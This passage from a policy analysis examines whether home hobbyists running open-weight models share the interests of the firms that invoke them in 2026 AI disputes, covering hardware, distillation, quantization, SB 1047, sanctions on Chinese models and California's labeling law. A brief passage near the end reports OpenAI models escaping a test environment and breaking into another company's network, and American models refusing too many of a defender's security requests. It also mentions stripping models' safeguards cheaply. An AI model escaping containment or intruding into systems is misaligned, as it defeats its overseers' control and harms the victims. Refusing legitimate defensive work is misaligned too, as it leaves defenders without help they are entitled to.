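| 8 GB | 25.32% | 35.01% | About 10 billion parameters |
| 12 GB | 12.88% | 20.81% | About 15 billion |
| 16 GB | 25.9% | 17.07% | About 20 billion |
| 24 GB | 5.43% | 2.32% | About 27 billion |

The July figures come from tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) and the November figures from HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026). Gamers did not replace that many cards in four months. Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*, thought the November swings looked more like a sampling error or a change in how Valve detects memory.

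The July figure for 16 GB was also suspicious. HotHardware pointed out that the most common card with that much memory had a share of only 2.4% and also comes in an 8 GB version. It guessed that Valve had counted many computers whose graphics chips borrow ordinary system memory, so November's lower figure may be more accurate. In both months, few gamers had a card that could hold a conventional model of 30 billion parameters.

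Some of them could run a mixture-of-experts model of that size anyway. In November, 37.38% of users had 32 GB of ordinary system memory. A 4-bit model with 35 billion parameters takes up about 19 GB, and if it uses only 3 billion of them per token, it reads less than 2 GB each time. Ordinary memory that delivers 80 GB per second could support almost 50 tokens per second in theory, though real speeds would be lower but still usable.

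The Steam survey covers gamers, and hobbyists who run models at home may own quite different machines. Macs are popular for local AI because the processor and graphics chip share one pool of memory, up to 128 GB on a laptop, but Valve (2026) found that only 1.92% of surveyed users in September had a Mac. The survey also misses people who don't play games, many of whom have no separate graphics card.

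A few enthusiasts link several ordinary machines together. *The Hardware Stood Still*, a newsletter piece from August 2026, describes people who did this because the 128 GB ceiling was rising too slowly for them. Holding K3's files would take 13 laptops with 128 GB each, or four of the 512 GB desktops that Apple has sold. Someone who owns four of those desktops is not much like the home tinkerer whom open-weight advocates describe.

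### How a large release can reach a home

A release that no home computer can run may still help hobbyists in six ways, three of which require someone to publish the weights of the largest models.

| Route | Must the largest weights be public? | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller versions | No | Anyone with a suitable computer |
| Distillation | No, but it helps | Anyone with a suitable computer, once somebody has made the small model |
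| Heavy quantization | Yes | Owners of machines with a lot of memory |
| Shared or rented machines | Yes | Groups, or people willing to pay by the hour |
| Cheaper hosted inference | Only for competition between hosts | Anyone with an internet connection |
| A permanent copy | Yes | Anyone with a large enough drive |

Smaller versions probably matter most for home users. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six models, from 0.9 billion parameters, for phones, to 375 billion. Other companies publish the weights of their small models but not their largest ones. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B takes up 15 GB and was one of the best models for home use in spring 2026, but Epoch AI lists the larger Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API. Google does the same with its open Gemma models and its closed Gemini models.

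Distillation can also work when the larger model's weights aren't public. In January 2025, DeepSeek used outputs from its R1 model, which has 671 billion parameters, to train a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's original model scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the distilled version scored 62%. DeepSeek could have published the distilled model and kept R1 closed.

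Public weights make distillation easier for people outside the company that trained the model. Anyone with the weights can see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, which teaches a small model more than the chosen token alone. Nobody can cut off access to the weights, either. Companies with closed models usually forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs, so an outsider who distills one risks losing their account or getting sued.

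Heavy quantization is the most direct way to fit a large model on a home computer, and it has sometimes worked well. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, which would take 142 GB at 4 bits each, slightly too much for a laptop with 128 GB of memory. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, a programmer known as antirez reduced the total to 80.8 GB by storing most of the experts at about 2 bits and the more sensitive parts at 8.

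But the benefit was small. The uncompressed DeepSeek model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, and Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 while needing less than a fifth of the memory. Compression lowers both scores, probably DeepSeek's by slightly more, so the two may perform equally well on a laptop. A larger model still holds more factual knowledge, which an overall score may not reflect.

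K3 is too large for this approach to help most people. Moonshot trained it to work at 4 bits, so its 1.4 TB size already reflects the saving that hobbyists usually make first. At about 2.3 bits, the average precision antirez reached, it would still need 800 GB. Even at 1 bit it would need 350 GB, or 11 of the largest gaming cards.

Hobbyists can also share or rent machines. The cloud company Hyperstack has published a guide to running Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 on a rented machine with eight graphics cards. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends systems with 64 or more accelerators for K3, but that advice is for serving many users efficiently. Far fewer chips can hold the model, and its model card lists a single Dell server as compatible. Renting lets a hobbyist choose the version and modify it, but the data still goes to somebody else's computer.

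Most hobbyists who use K3 will probably use it through hosted inference. Moonshot AI charges $15 per million output tokens, compared with the $50 that *HARISSA* gives for a frontier model. Moonshot could have offered that price without publishing the model, but publication lets other companies compete with Moonshot, and Nvidia already offers K3 as a trial service. The savings to users from this competition are hard to estimate because prices were falling anyway. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. It attributes the fall to economic forces as well as better hardware and algorithms.

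The remaining benefit is a permanent copy. K3 fits on a 2 TB drive, so a hobbyist can keep it even though no computer in the house can run it. This would reassure someone like the blogger techtipsy, who started using local models after a hosted one shut down. Other hosts can also keep offering K3 from their own copies if Moonshot withdraws it.

A hobbyist who keeps the file hoping to run it someday will probably be disappointed. The maximum memory of a MacBook Pro stayed at 128 GB from 2024 to 2026, while the score of the best model that fits on one rose from 10 to 47 on the same index. At these rates, a small model will match K3 long before an ordinary home computer can hold K3.

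### How far home models trail the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models for a single gaming card trailed the best models of any kind by 6 to 12 months. It counted models of up to 28 billion parameters for the 24 GB RTX 4090, and up to 40 billion once the 32 GB RTX 5090 was available. It fitted one straight line to the scores of the best small open models over time and another to the scores of the best models overall. The lag is the average time between the two lines.

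| Measure | What it tests | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A mix of benchmarks, including the next two | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Difficult multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers people prefer | 12.4 months |

OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024. Seven months later, EXAONE 4.0 32B, a model from the South Korean company LG that fits on one graphics card, scored 74%.

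Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the real delay may be longer. The longest delay in the table comes from people's votes, which fits that concern. But small models were gaining 125 points a year in those votes, compared with 80 for frontier models, so the gap was closing. The estimate also leaves out models that only partly fit on the card, and Epoch thinks including them would shorten the delay modestly.

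More recent estimates mostly concern open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which also combines many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. When it required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher than the leading model's, the average lag rose to six months.

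Epoch thinks even these figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed companies do not release all their best models. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used a simpler method in June and got a similar result. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 had matched the score of GPT-5.4, a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but by then the leading closed model was well ahead of both.

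Hobbyists face longer delays than these, because most of the leading open-weight models do not fit on a home computer. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a home-sized model with 35 billion parameters, came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leading model at the end of March 2025, scored 144.6 in Epoch's separate data on the frontier. The delay was therefore about 11 months, toward the upper end of the 2025 estimate.

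This figure is rough. The uncertainty in the small model's score allows for a delay of about 6 to 17 months, and the score is for Alibaba's hosted version, which could perform differently from a compressed copy on a home computer. One model also cannot establish a trend, but the result is evidence against the idea that small models have fallen far behind since 2025.

Enthusiasts also disagree about the delay. The investor Tunguz wrote in 2026 that a laptop can match a frontier model within three to four months, about the delay others measured for open models of any size. Osman (2026) forecast in a conference talk, *The Desktop Frontier*, that one RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. Since GLM-5.2 trailed the closed models by more than three months, this implies a total delay of about 21 months. Some of the disagreement comes from what people mean by matching. A model can match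 another on exam questions and still be worse at long jobs, where it has to keep track of a lot of text and an early mistake can ruin the later work.

All of these figures assume a better machine than most people own, though an 8 GB card can sometimes come close. In May 2025, DeepSeek released an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a new version of R1, and in Epoch AI's data it scored 61% on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o1-mini had reached that level in September 2024, eight to nine months earlier. This was an unusually good small model on one benchmark, so the typical delay for such cards is probably longer.

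The delay may hardly matter for everyday questions. *Intelligence per Watt* found that local models could match hosted ones on 71.3% of queries in 2025, up from 23.2% in 2023. A hobbyist who mostly wants help with e-mail and short scripts already has a good enough model and loses little when a company keeps its largest model closed.

### Who gains most from the largest weights

A cloud company can sell access to K3, and a startup can build a product on it and switch hosts if its current one raises prices. For both, running such a large model is a business expense. A hobbyist gets cheaper tokens, a copy of the weights to keep and perhaps a better small model later. Hobbyists therefore have a weaker direct stake in the largest releases than the firms that sometimes invoke them.

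Hobbyists' indirect stake is harder to measure. The Nvidia scientist Siddhartha Jain was right that the open-source community depends on models from large organizations, but hobbyists depend most on small models. They could still download models such as Qwen3.6 27B if a rule led companies to withhold only their largest weights, but they would lose nearly everything they run if it made companies nervous about publishing anything.

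The largest releases may still be part of the reason the small ones are good. Outsiders can distill a public model into small ones that its maker would not bother to build, such as one that is good at Finnish. A company whose rivals publish huge models may also feel more pressure to publish something itself. Neither effect has been measured. Alibaba and Google have published good small models while keeping their largest ones closed, but they might not have done so without open competitors.

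### Today's frontier and tomorrow's home models

If the delay is about a year, a hobbyist who will never run K3 still has reason to care about rules written for models like it, because a model with similar abilities may soon fit on a gaming card. Whether the rules would cover that model depends on how they define the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. A fixed compute threshold would soon stop covering new models with that ability, including most small ones, while a rule based on capability would keep covering them and could eventually apply to the models people run at home.

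The risks spread in the same way. The computing power that the largest models require is a barrier to misuse, as Tse and colleagues argue, but only until a smaller model can do the same thing. The UK AI Security Institute estimated the delay in cyber capabilities for the leading open-weight models, not for those that fit on one graphics card. Home models may trail by more, since a serious attack can involve many steps and a lot of text, which are harder to handle with limited memory.

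A one-year delay would still help against some dangers. Software companies can use the strongest models to find and fix flaws in their products before people with gaming computers can use similar models to look for them, though the fixes only protect customers who install the updates. The delay would help much less against fraud, because fraud relies on people believing convincing messages, and no one can fix that weakness in a year.

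## Whom the disputed rules would have reached

Most of the AI rules that firms have fought since 2024 would have placed no legal duty on a hobbyist. California's SB 1047 set thresholds millions of times higher than an ordinary home project would reach, and most federal proposals of 2026 concerned companies and government contractors. The main exception is California's AI Transparency Act, whose wording since September 2026 has been broad enough to cover one person who publishes an image generator from home.

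The table shows the likely effects of six rules from three disputes.

| Rule | Hobbyist | Startup | Frontier developer | Cloud or chip company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | No duty, but perhaps fewer large open models | No duty unless it spent over $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning | Safety plan, yearly audit, shutdown ability, liability | Cloud companies check their biggest customers; no duty for chip makers |
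| Sanctions on Chinese AI companies, considered in 2026 | Might lose legal access to new models | Might have to replace the model in its product | Less competition for US companies | Cloud companies might have to stop offering the models; chip makers might lose some demand |
| Mandatory testing, as Anthropic proposes | Unclear for people who publish modified copies | No duty if its models are less capable | Tests before release | No direct duty |
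| Federal procurement bans, proposed in 2026 | No duty | Could lose government customers | Could gain government customers | Could lose government sales that involve Chinese models |
| Disclosure of Chinese models, considered in November 2026 | No duty | Notice on its website | Notice if it uses one | Notice if it uses one |
| AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2026 | Duties for anyone who publishes an image, video or audio generator | The same duties | The same duties | Model-hosting sites must not knowingly offer systems that leave out the required labels |

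### SB 1047 and a fine-tune at home

SB 1047 would have applied to "covered models", whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have counted as a developer under the bill only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token. Fine-tuning a model of 7 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, about as much text as several hundred novels, therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^18 operations. The bill's threshold was about seven million times higher. A gaming card that sustains 50 trillion operations per second would finish the job in about a day but would need about 19,000 years to reach the threshold.

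This project would not have been covered anyway, because the threshold applied only to fine-tuning a covered model. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of what the bill required for a model to be covered. A hobbyist who rented machines to fine-tune Kimi K3 on the same 100 million tokens would also have fallen short, since the threshold was almost 500,000 times the computation needed.

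In its letter to Wiener, a16z warned that the law would apply to "anyone" who modified a covered model. Earlier drafts may have implied this, but it was not true of the bill that reached the governor. Users on r/LocalLLaMA objected that nobody can shut down downloaded copies, but the final bill's shutdown requirement applied only to models and copies that developers controlled.

The Nvidia scientist Siddhartha Jain had a better objection, that large companies might stop publishing weights, and SB 1047 did give them some reason to. The bill required a developer to take reasonable care that neither its model nor any derivative posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of disasters such as a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. A copy that a stranger had fine-tuned below the threshold still counted as a derivative. Companies with closed models can watch for misuse and close accounts,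 but a company that published its weights would have remained responsible for copies it could not see or recall, so its lawyers might well have advised against publishing.

How much hobbyists would have lost depends on which models companies would have withheld. Meta's largest model in the summer of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, which was below the bill's training-compute threshold. Models that fit on a home computer were much further below it. A company could also have distilled a covered model into a small one and published only the small one. The small model would probably not have counted as a derivative, because it is not a copy.

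Even K3 might have fallen below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. By the same formula, Moonshot AI would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, more than four times the 36 trillion that Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 models in 2025. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, which can add a lot of compute, and starting in 2027 a state agency could have changed the threshold. Still, the bill's opponents and supporters may both have overestimated how many open models it would affect.

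Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for reasons that had little to do with hobbyists. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill set strict standards by model size without adequately considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. In his veto message, he also warned that small, specialized models could be as dangerous as large ones. A law that fixed this problem could easily have reached more hobbyists than SB 1047 did.

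The law firm Linklaters notes that the veto followed strong opposition from Silicon Valley and some prominent members of Newsom's own party. That does not show which of them, if any, persuaded him. He signed 17 other AI bills in the same period.

### How later laws treat small developers

The privacy group EPIC describes SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, as a pared-down version of SB 1047. SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish safety protocols and report critical incidents. *California's newly signed AI law* (Edwards, 2025) puts the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, which excludes hobbyists and nearly all startups.

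The European Union's AI Act protects small developers in several ways. Its rules for general-purpose models exempt many open-source releases from some of the paperwork. Stricter duties still apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the 7-billion-parameter model above, that threshold would be 50,000 times the hobbyist's 4.2 × 10^18 operations.

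The European law also explicitly exempts individuals from the duties of AI users when they use a system for a "purely personal non-professional activity". This protects someone who runs a model at home, but not necessarily someone who publishes one.

### The 2026 dispute over Chinese models

The mid-July release of Kimi K3, a model close to the American frontier, brought the argument to Washington. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes the release as the trigger for the industry's campaign. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), officials were considering ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models, such as procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings. Most of the options they were considering fell short of the "ban" that companies opposed.

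SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department considered an earlier option in 2025, adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which would have effectively banned American companies from using their models without a license. That probably overstates the effect. The list mainly restricts what people may send to a company, and anyone can still download models from Zhipu (also known as Z.AI), which has been on the list since January 2025. However, a cautious hosting site might have removed a newly listed company's files.

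Treasury sanctions would have been a more serious threat to hobbyists. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctioning companies that had copied American models through distillation, and the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of doing so to train K3. Sanctions generally forbid Americans, including individuals, to deal with a listed company. A long-standing exemption in US law for informational materials might protect a free download, but whether it covers model weights is unsettled.

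Nearly 200 startups and most of the large AI companies wrote to oppose restrictions. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign the industry letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

Members of Congress then pressed the administration with different demands. On July 29 the Republican senator Cotton (2026) asked the Commerce Department to bar more Chinese models from federal agencies and to forbid all government contractors to use them. He also wanted the government to support American open models, so that as many "firms, researchers, and institutions" as possible could use AI. Five Democrats argued in a letter of August 3 (U.S. Senate, 2026) that unpredictable limits on American models were driving customers to Chinese ones. They said developers, cloud providers, business customers, operators of critical infrastructure and allies needed clear rules. Neither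 letter mentions people who run models at home.

The Democrats' main example did affect people at home, but it concerned closed models. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the last restrictions 18 days later. A hobbyist running a downloaded model would have been unaffected, which supports the case for local inference better than any of the letters' arguments about American leadership.

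On August 4 the White House gave companies a framework for testing frontier models that exempts American open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the White House is asking companies to voluntarily submit closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities before release. Open-weight models might need review later if they made a breakthrough. The exemption covers both hobbyists and large publishers of open weights. The administration did not publish the framework, so its reasons for the exemption are hard to judge, and the exemption is weak evidence that the July letter worked.

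Two proposals in Congress were narrower than a ban but would have covered modified models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, that would forbid federal agencies to buy or use Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defense bill would do much the same for the Defense Department, and it lists fine-tuning, distillation, quantization and merging as ways of producing a "derivative model". Hobbyists use nearly all of these techniques, but the section would bind only the department and its suppliers, so it would not affect hobbyists unless they had a business that sold to the military.

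By November 20 the administration was considering a rule that would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The article cites Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, as an example. By then, the dispute had led to no new restrictions or penalties on Chinese AI companies. Such a notice might lose customers for a startup with a Chinese model in its product, but a hobbyist would have no customers to notify.

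On the same day, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation. They had requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. In the foreword, the chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei equipment, which American phone companies bought because it was cheap and Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace. They warn that a model is harder to trace because a user can download it, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. This accurately describes open-weight development, including what hobbyists do, but the chairmen are concerned about American businesses and critical infrastructure.

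### Anthropic's position and its critics

In Anthropic's July 27 post, Amodei argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, since criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He asked instead for tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

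Chip controls would not stop a hobbyist in the United States from buying a gaming card. A crackdown on distillation could slow the supply of good small models, but it would not restrict some of the most useful distillation. DeepSeek, for example, took nothing from an American company when it trained a model small enough to run at home on the outputs of its own R1. The crackdown would mainly affect the quality of the large Chinese models from which such small models are distilled.

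Companies can also restrict distillation without a new law. Zhou reports that Anthropic introduced technical defenses in October, and that the company said they cut by 90% to 99% the amount of reasoning text outsiders could extract. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts and acknowledged that the measures might disrupt legitimate users, who could include a hobbyist building a small model from Claude's answers.

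Mandatory testing is the proposal most likely to cause problems for hobbyists. Amodei praised industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and academia, and a small model trained at home would presumably be exempt too. But a hobbyist can take a very capable model, remove its refusals and post the result. This takes almost no computation, so a compute threshold like SB 1047's would not cover it. A rule based on capability might, because the modified copy can do roughly what the original can, with fewer safeguards.

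Amodei did not discuss who would have to test such a copy. Requiring the hobbyist to do it would be unrealistic, but exempting the copy would let anyone remove the safeguards the original had when it passed. The best solution is probably to test the original on the assumption that someone will remove its safeguards. Hobbyists would then have no duties, though more large models might fail and never reach the public.

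Masnick rejected the idea that distillation is theft. He argued that a model trained on another model's answers learns from them much as Anthropic's models learned from books, some of them pirated. He also doubted that Moonshot could have distilled K3 from Fable 5, which had not been available for long. The comparison with books is a fair criticism of Anthropic's consistency, but it does not address Amodei's security argument that distillation helps an authoritarian government catch up.

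Other critics said restrictions would mostly help closed-model companies. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, found Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warned that limiting access might favor large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American companies from competition and said this had never been his goal. Expensive tests could have a similar but smaller effect, since Anthropic can afford them more easily than a startup.

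### The risk of releasing the largest weights

Amodei argues for testing open models before release because they are hard to control afterward. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and treatments take years.

In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, argues that the ability to withdraw a model is overrated because a company can cut off only its own customers, and the people Amodei fears were never customers. That goes too far, because attackers do use hosted models and companies do close their accounts. Krikorian is more convincing when he points out that most of the labs publishing the strongest open weights are outside Washington's reach. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also concludes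 that developers lose control once they publish weights, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

The committees' evidence makes the danger look more immediate. The committees cite an American developer's report that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer has a commercial interest in that comparison, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology separately judged Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The committees add that someone could strip the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

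That price weakens the argument that only a well-resourced actor could misuse the largest models. A few thousand dollars is about the price of a good gaming computer, and an attacker can rent the machines to run the model. A malicious tinkerer who rents them is therefore more realistic than the memory requirements suggest.

Defenders benefit from open weights too. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network. According to the five senators, that company had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too many of its requests. This illustrates what the industry letter meant by giving defenders access, but it is only one case. The committees' account of an attacker using a DeepSeek model to breach South Korean banks is also a single case. Neither shows whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more overall, so Amodei's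 demand for testing is easier to defend than his guess about the answer.

### A California law that can reach one person

The third dispute concerned fake images, video and sound. SB 942, California's AI Transparency Act of 2024, requires companies to put a hidden, machine-readable label in the images, video and audio their systems generate. It originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly users, so a hobbyist's own model was exempt. But the law could still affect a hobbyist who used a covered company's model under license. If the company learned that the hobbyist had removed the model's ability to add the label, it had to revoke the license within 96 hours, according to the text in Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act*. The hobbyist then had to stop using the model.

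In 2026 the legislature considered SB 1000, a bill to revise the law. In June, GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs objected that the revocation duty conflicted with open-source licenses. GitHub explained that these licenses are meant to be permanent, so that people can build on each other's work without fear of losing permission. The coalition preferred the European approach, in which a developer only has to tell later users about good practice.

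The free-software advocate Kühn (2026) disagreed in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*. He argued that permissive licenses such as MIT's let distributors add their own terms, and that stricter ones such as the GPL already have a clause for conflicts with the law. He also said that the systems at issue were not free software and that GitHub had not named any model the law would block.

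Kühn is right that the coalition gave no example, but a plausible one was FLUX.1 schnell, an image model that Black Forest Labs had released under the permissive Apache license. The company could add terms to future models but not to copies people already had. Purists might still agree with Kühn that the model was not free software, but that view would not help a hobbyist who relied on the license.

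The Software Freedom Conservancy (2026), the charity that published Kühn's article, also offered Californians a template letter to send to their senators. Its fictional author is "J. Hobbyist", a proud contributor to open source who accuses the companies of misunderstanding licenses on purpose. The letter is one of the few texts in these disputes written in a hobbyist's name, and it opposes the industry's position. In Saward's terms it is still a representative claim, but people could accept it by signing and sending the letter or reject it by ignoring it. The template does not show how many did either.

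SB 1000 also removed the threshold of a million users, a change that mattered more to individuals than the licenses both sides were arguing about. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) listed the removal as a major change in its June analysis, when the bill had no registered opposition. GitHub's announcement raised only the licensing problem.

SB 1000 became law on September 30. The text published by CalMatters (2026) defines a covered provider as any "person that creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. That appears to include someone who fine-tunes an image model and posts it online, though a court might decide that fine-tuning doesn't produce a new system. Such a person would have to include the hidden label where technically feasible and offer a free tool for checking it. The penalty is $5,000 per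 violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a month of noncompliance could cost $150,000. Someone who runs an image model privately is not a provider, and the labeling duties don't apply to text, so most of the models discussed on r/LocalLLaMA are unaffected.

Two clauses make the law easier to comply with. One lets a provider direct people to someone else's checking tool instead of building one. The other requires a permanent label only where "technically feasible," which it may not be for an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can delete the code that adds the label. But a hobbyist cannot be sure that a prosecutor would agree, and probably can't afford legal advice on the question.

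The final law also softened the revocation duty. A provider who knows that an identifiable licensee has broken the rules now has 72 hours to end the license or send a notice. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it and to report back. Providers don't have to monitor anyone. The coalition got an alternative to revocation, although the new process is stricter than the European model it wanted. TechNet, an industry association, had separately asked lawmakers to put more of the responsibility on licensees, so it is unclear from the final wording whose letter led to the change.

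The law may first affect hobbyists through the sites that host their work. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) added a rule, effective January 2027, that forbids hosting sites from knowingly offering systems that don't add the labels. Because this rule has no user threshold, it also covers small publishers' models. Hugging Face might find it cheaper to remove an amateur's image model than to check it.

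The legislature had a reason to reach small publishers. The Assembly committee describes people using open-source models to make apps that turn ordinary photographs of schoolgirls into fake nudes. This harm doesn't require a frontier model or a large company, so a rule with a high compute threshold would miss much of it.

### When the home tinkerer fits the argument

Invoking the home tinkerer makes sense when a rule would impose a duty on people at home or take away models they can run. Sanctions on Alibaba could take away such models, since its Qwen models are among the best for home use. Sanctions on Moonshot alone would matter much less, because hardly anyone can run its K3 model at home. A capability-based testing rule could impose a duty on hobbyists if it covered people who publish modified copies. A rule for large companies could affect hobbyists only if it led those companies to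 withhold models that hobbyists use.

Of the disputed rules, the AI Transparency Act fits the home tinkerer best, but the companies' public objection was mainly about license terms. A hobbyist who publishes image models would have gained more from an exemption for small, noncommercial publishers, or from a clear statement of what counts as feasible for open weights. Such an exemption would have had to address the people who publish the models used to make the fake nudes, since many of them could also claim to be hobbyists.

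## What the firms did with their own models and products

Release decisions are a better test than letters of whether firms share hobbyists' interests, because opposing a rule costs a company little, while publishing a model it could have sold may cost it a lot. If firms and hobbyists want the same thing, the firms should keep providing it even when it reduces their sales. Firms have served hobbyists well with small models, but several of the largest signatories keep their best models closed. The firms' interests conflict with hobbyists' on hardware.

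### Why a company gives weights away

One common reason to give a model away is to sell a complement, something people use together with the model. Suppose a customer will pay up to $100 for a job that needs both a model and time on a chip. The chip's owner can charge at most $40 if the model costs $60, but up to $100 if the model is free. Likewise, a hobbyist who spends nothing on models has more money left for a graphics card.

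Firms may also publish a model so that outsiders will help improve it. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) describes a trade-off between this faster improvement and the money a firm could earn immediately by selling access. In Habibi's theory, a firm with few products of its own prefers the money, while a firm that owns most of the products built on AI has little need for outsiders. Firms in between are the most likely to publish.

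Habibi also compared actual releases. For every 10 points by which a model beat the best existing open model on a 100-point scale, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish it. This is only a correlation from the early years of language models, but it suggests that companies are more willing to publish a model when they have less to lose by doing so.

In 2024, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta gave Llama away because it needed the best technology without being locked into a competitor's closed system, according to TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'*. He also wrote that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so giving Llama away did not reduce its revenue. Meta began selling access in 2026, when Muse Spark 1.1 became the first model available through its own paid API, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*.

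### What the signatories sell

The companies that signed the July letter gain from open weights in different ways.

| Type of signatory | What it sells | How open weights help it | Does a hobbyist need the same thing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker, such as Nvidia | Chips for training and running models | More customers, many of them too small to design their own chips | Partly: good models, but also cheap chips |
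| Cloud provider, such as Microsoft | Rented computers and hosted models | More models to host without paying to train them | Only for models too big to run at home |
| Model developer, such as Meta | Advertising and access to models | Outside improvements, wider use, political support | Yes, if the model is small enough |
| Model host, such as Hugging Face | Paid accounts, storage and computing | More models attract more users | Yes, but any reliable site would do |
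| Investor, such as Emergence Capital | Nothing directly; it owns shares in startups | Its startups pay less and can change suppliers | Partly: control over the model |

Nvidia hopes to sell more chips, but it also has a defensive motive. Its biggest customers can afford to design their own chips, and Forlini (2026) notes in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for ways to depend less on Nvidia. Companies that run open models on their own servers usually have no such alternative, as Tom's Hardware points out in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). Hobbyists don't have one either, but they buy only one card at a time.

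Nvidia also publishes models. In June it released Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 275 GB, so a hobbyist would need nine of Nvidia's top gaming cards to hold them.

CUDA, the software that ties many customers to Nvidia's chips, is still proprietary. A commenter on the Tom's Hardware article told Jensen Huang to open it too, so that AMD and Intel could make it work on their chips. Opening CUDA would be a fair test of Nvidia's commitment to openness, because it would make it easier for customers to buy other companies' chips, while free models raise demand for Nvidia's.

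The venture capital firm Emergence was unusually direct about its reasons in *Why We Signed an Industry-Wide Letter on Open Weights* (2026): "Commoditize the tool, protect what you build on top of it." It wants founders to be able to adapt a model, keep data in-house and avoid a supplier that changes the price or the model overnight. Members of r/LocalLLaMA also complained about such sudden changes. But hobbyists often give away what they build on top of a model, which Emergence wants its companies to protect. The firm also says it is fine for some companies to stay closed.

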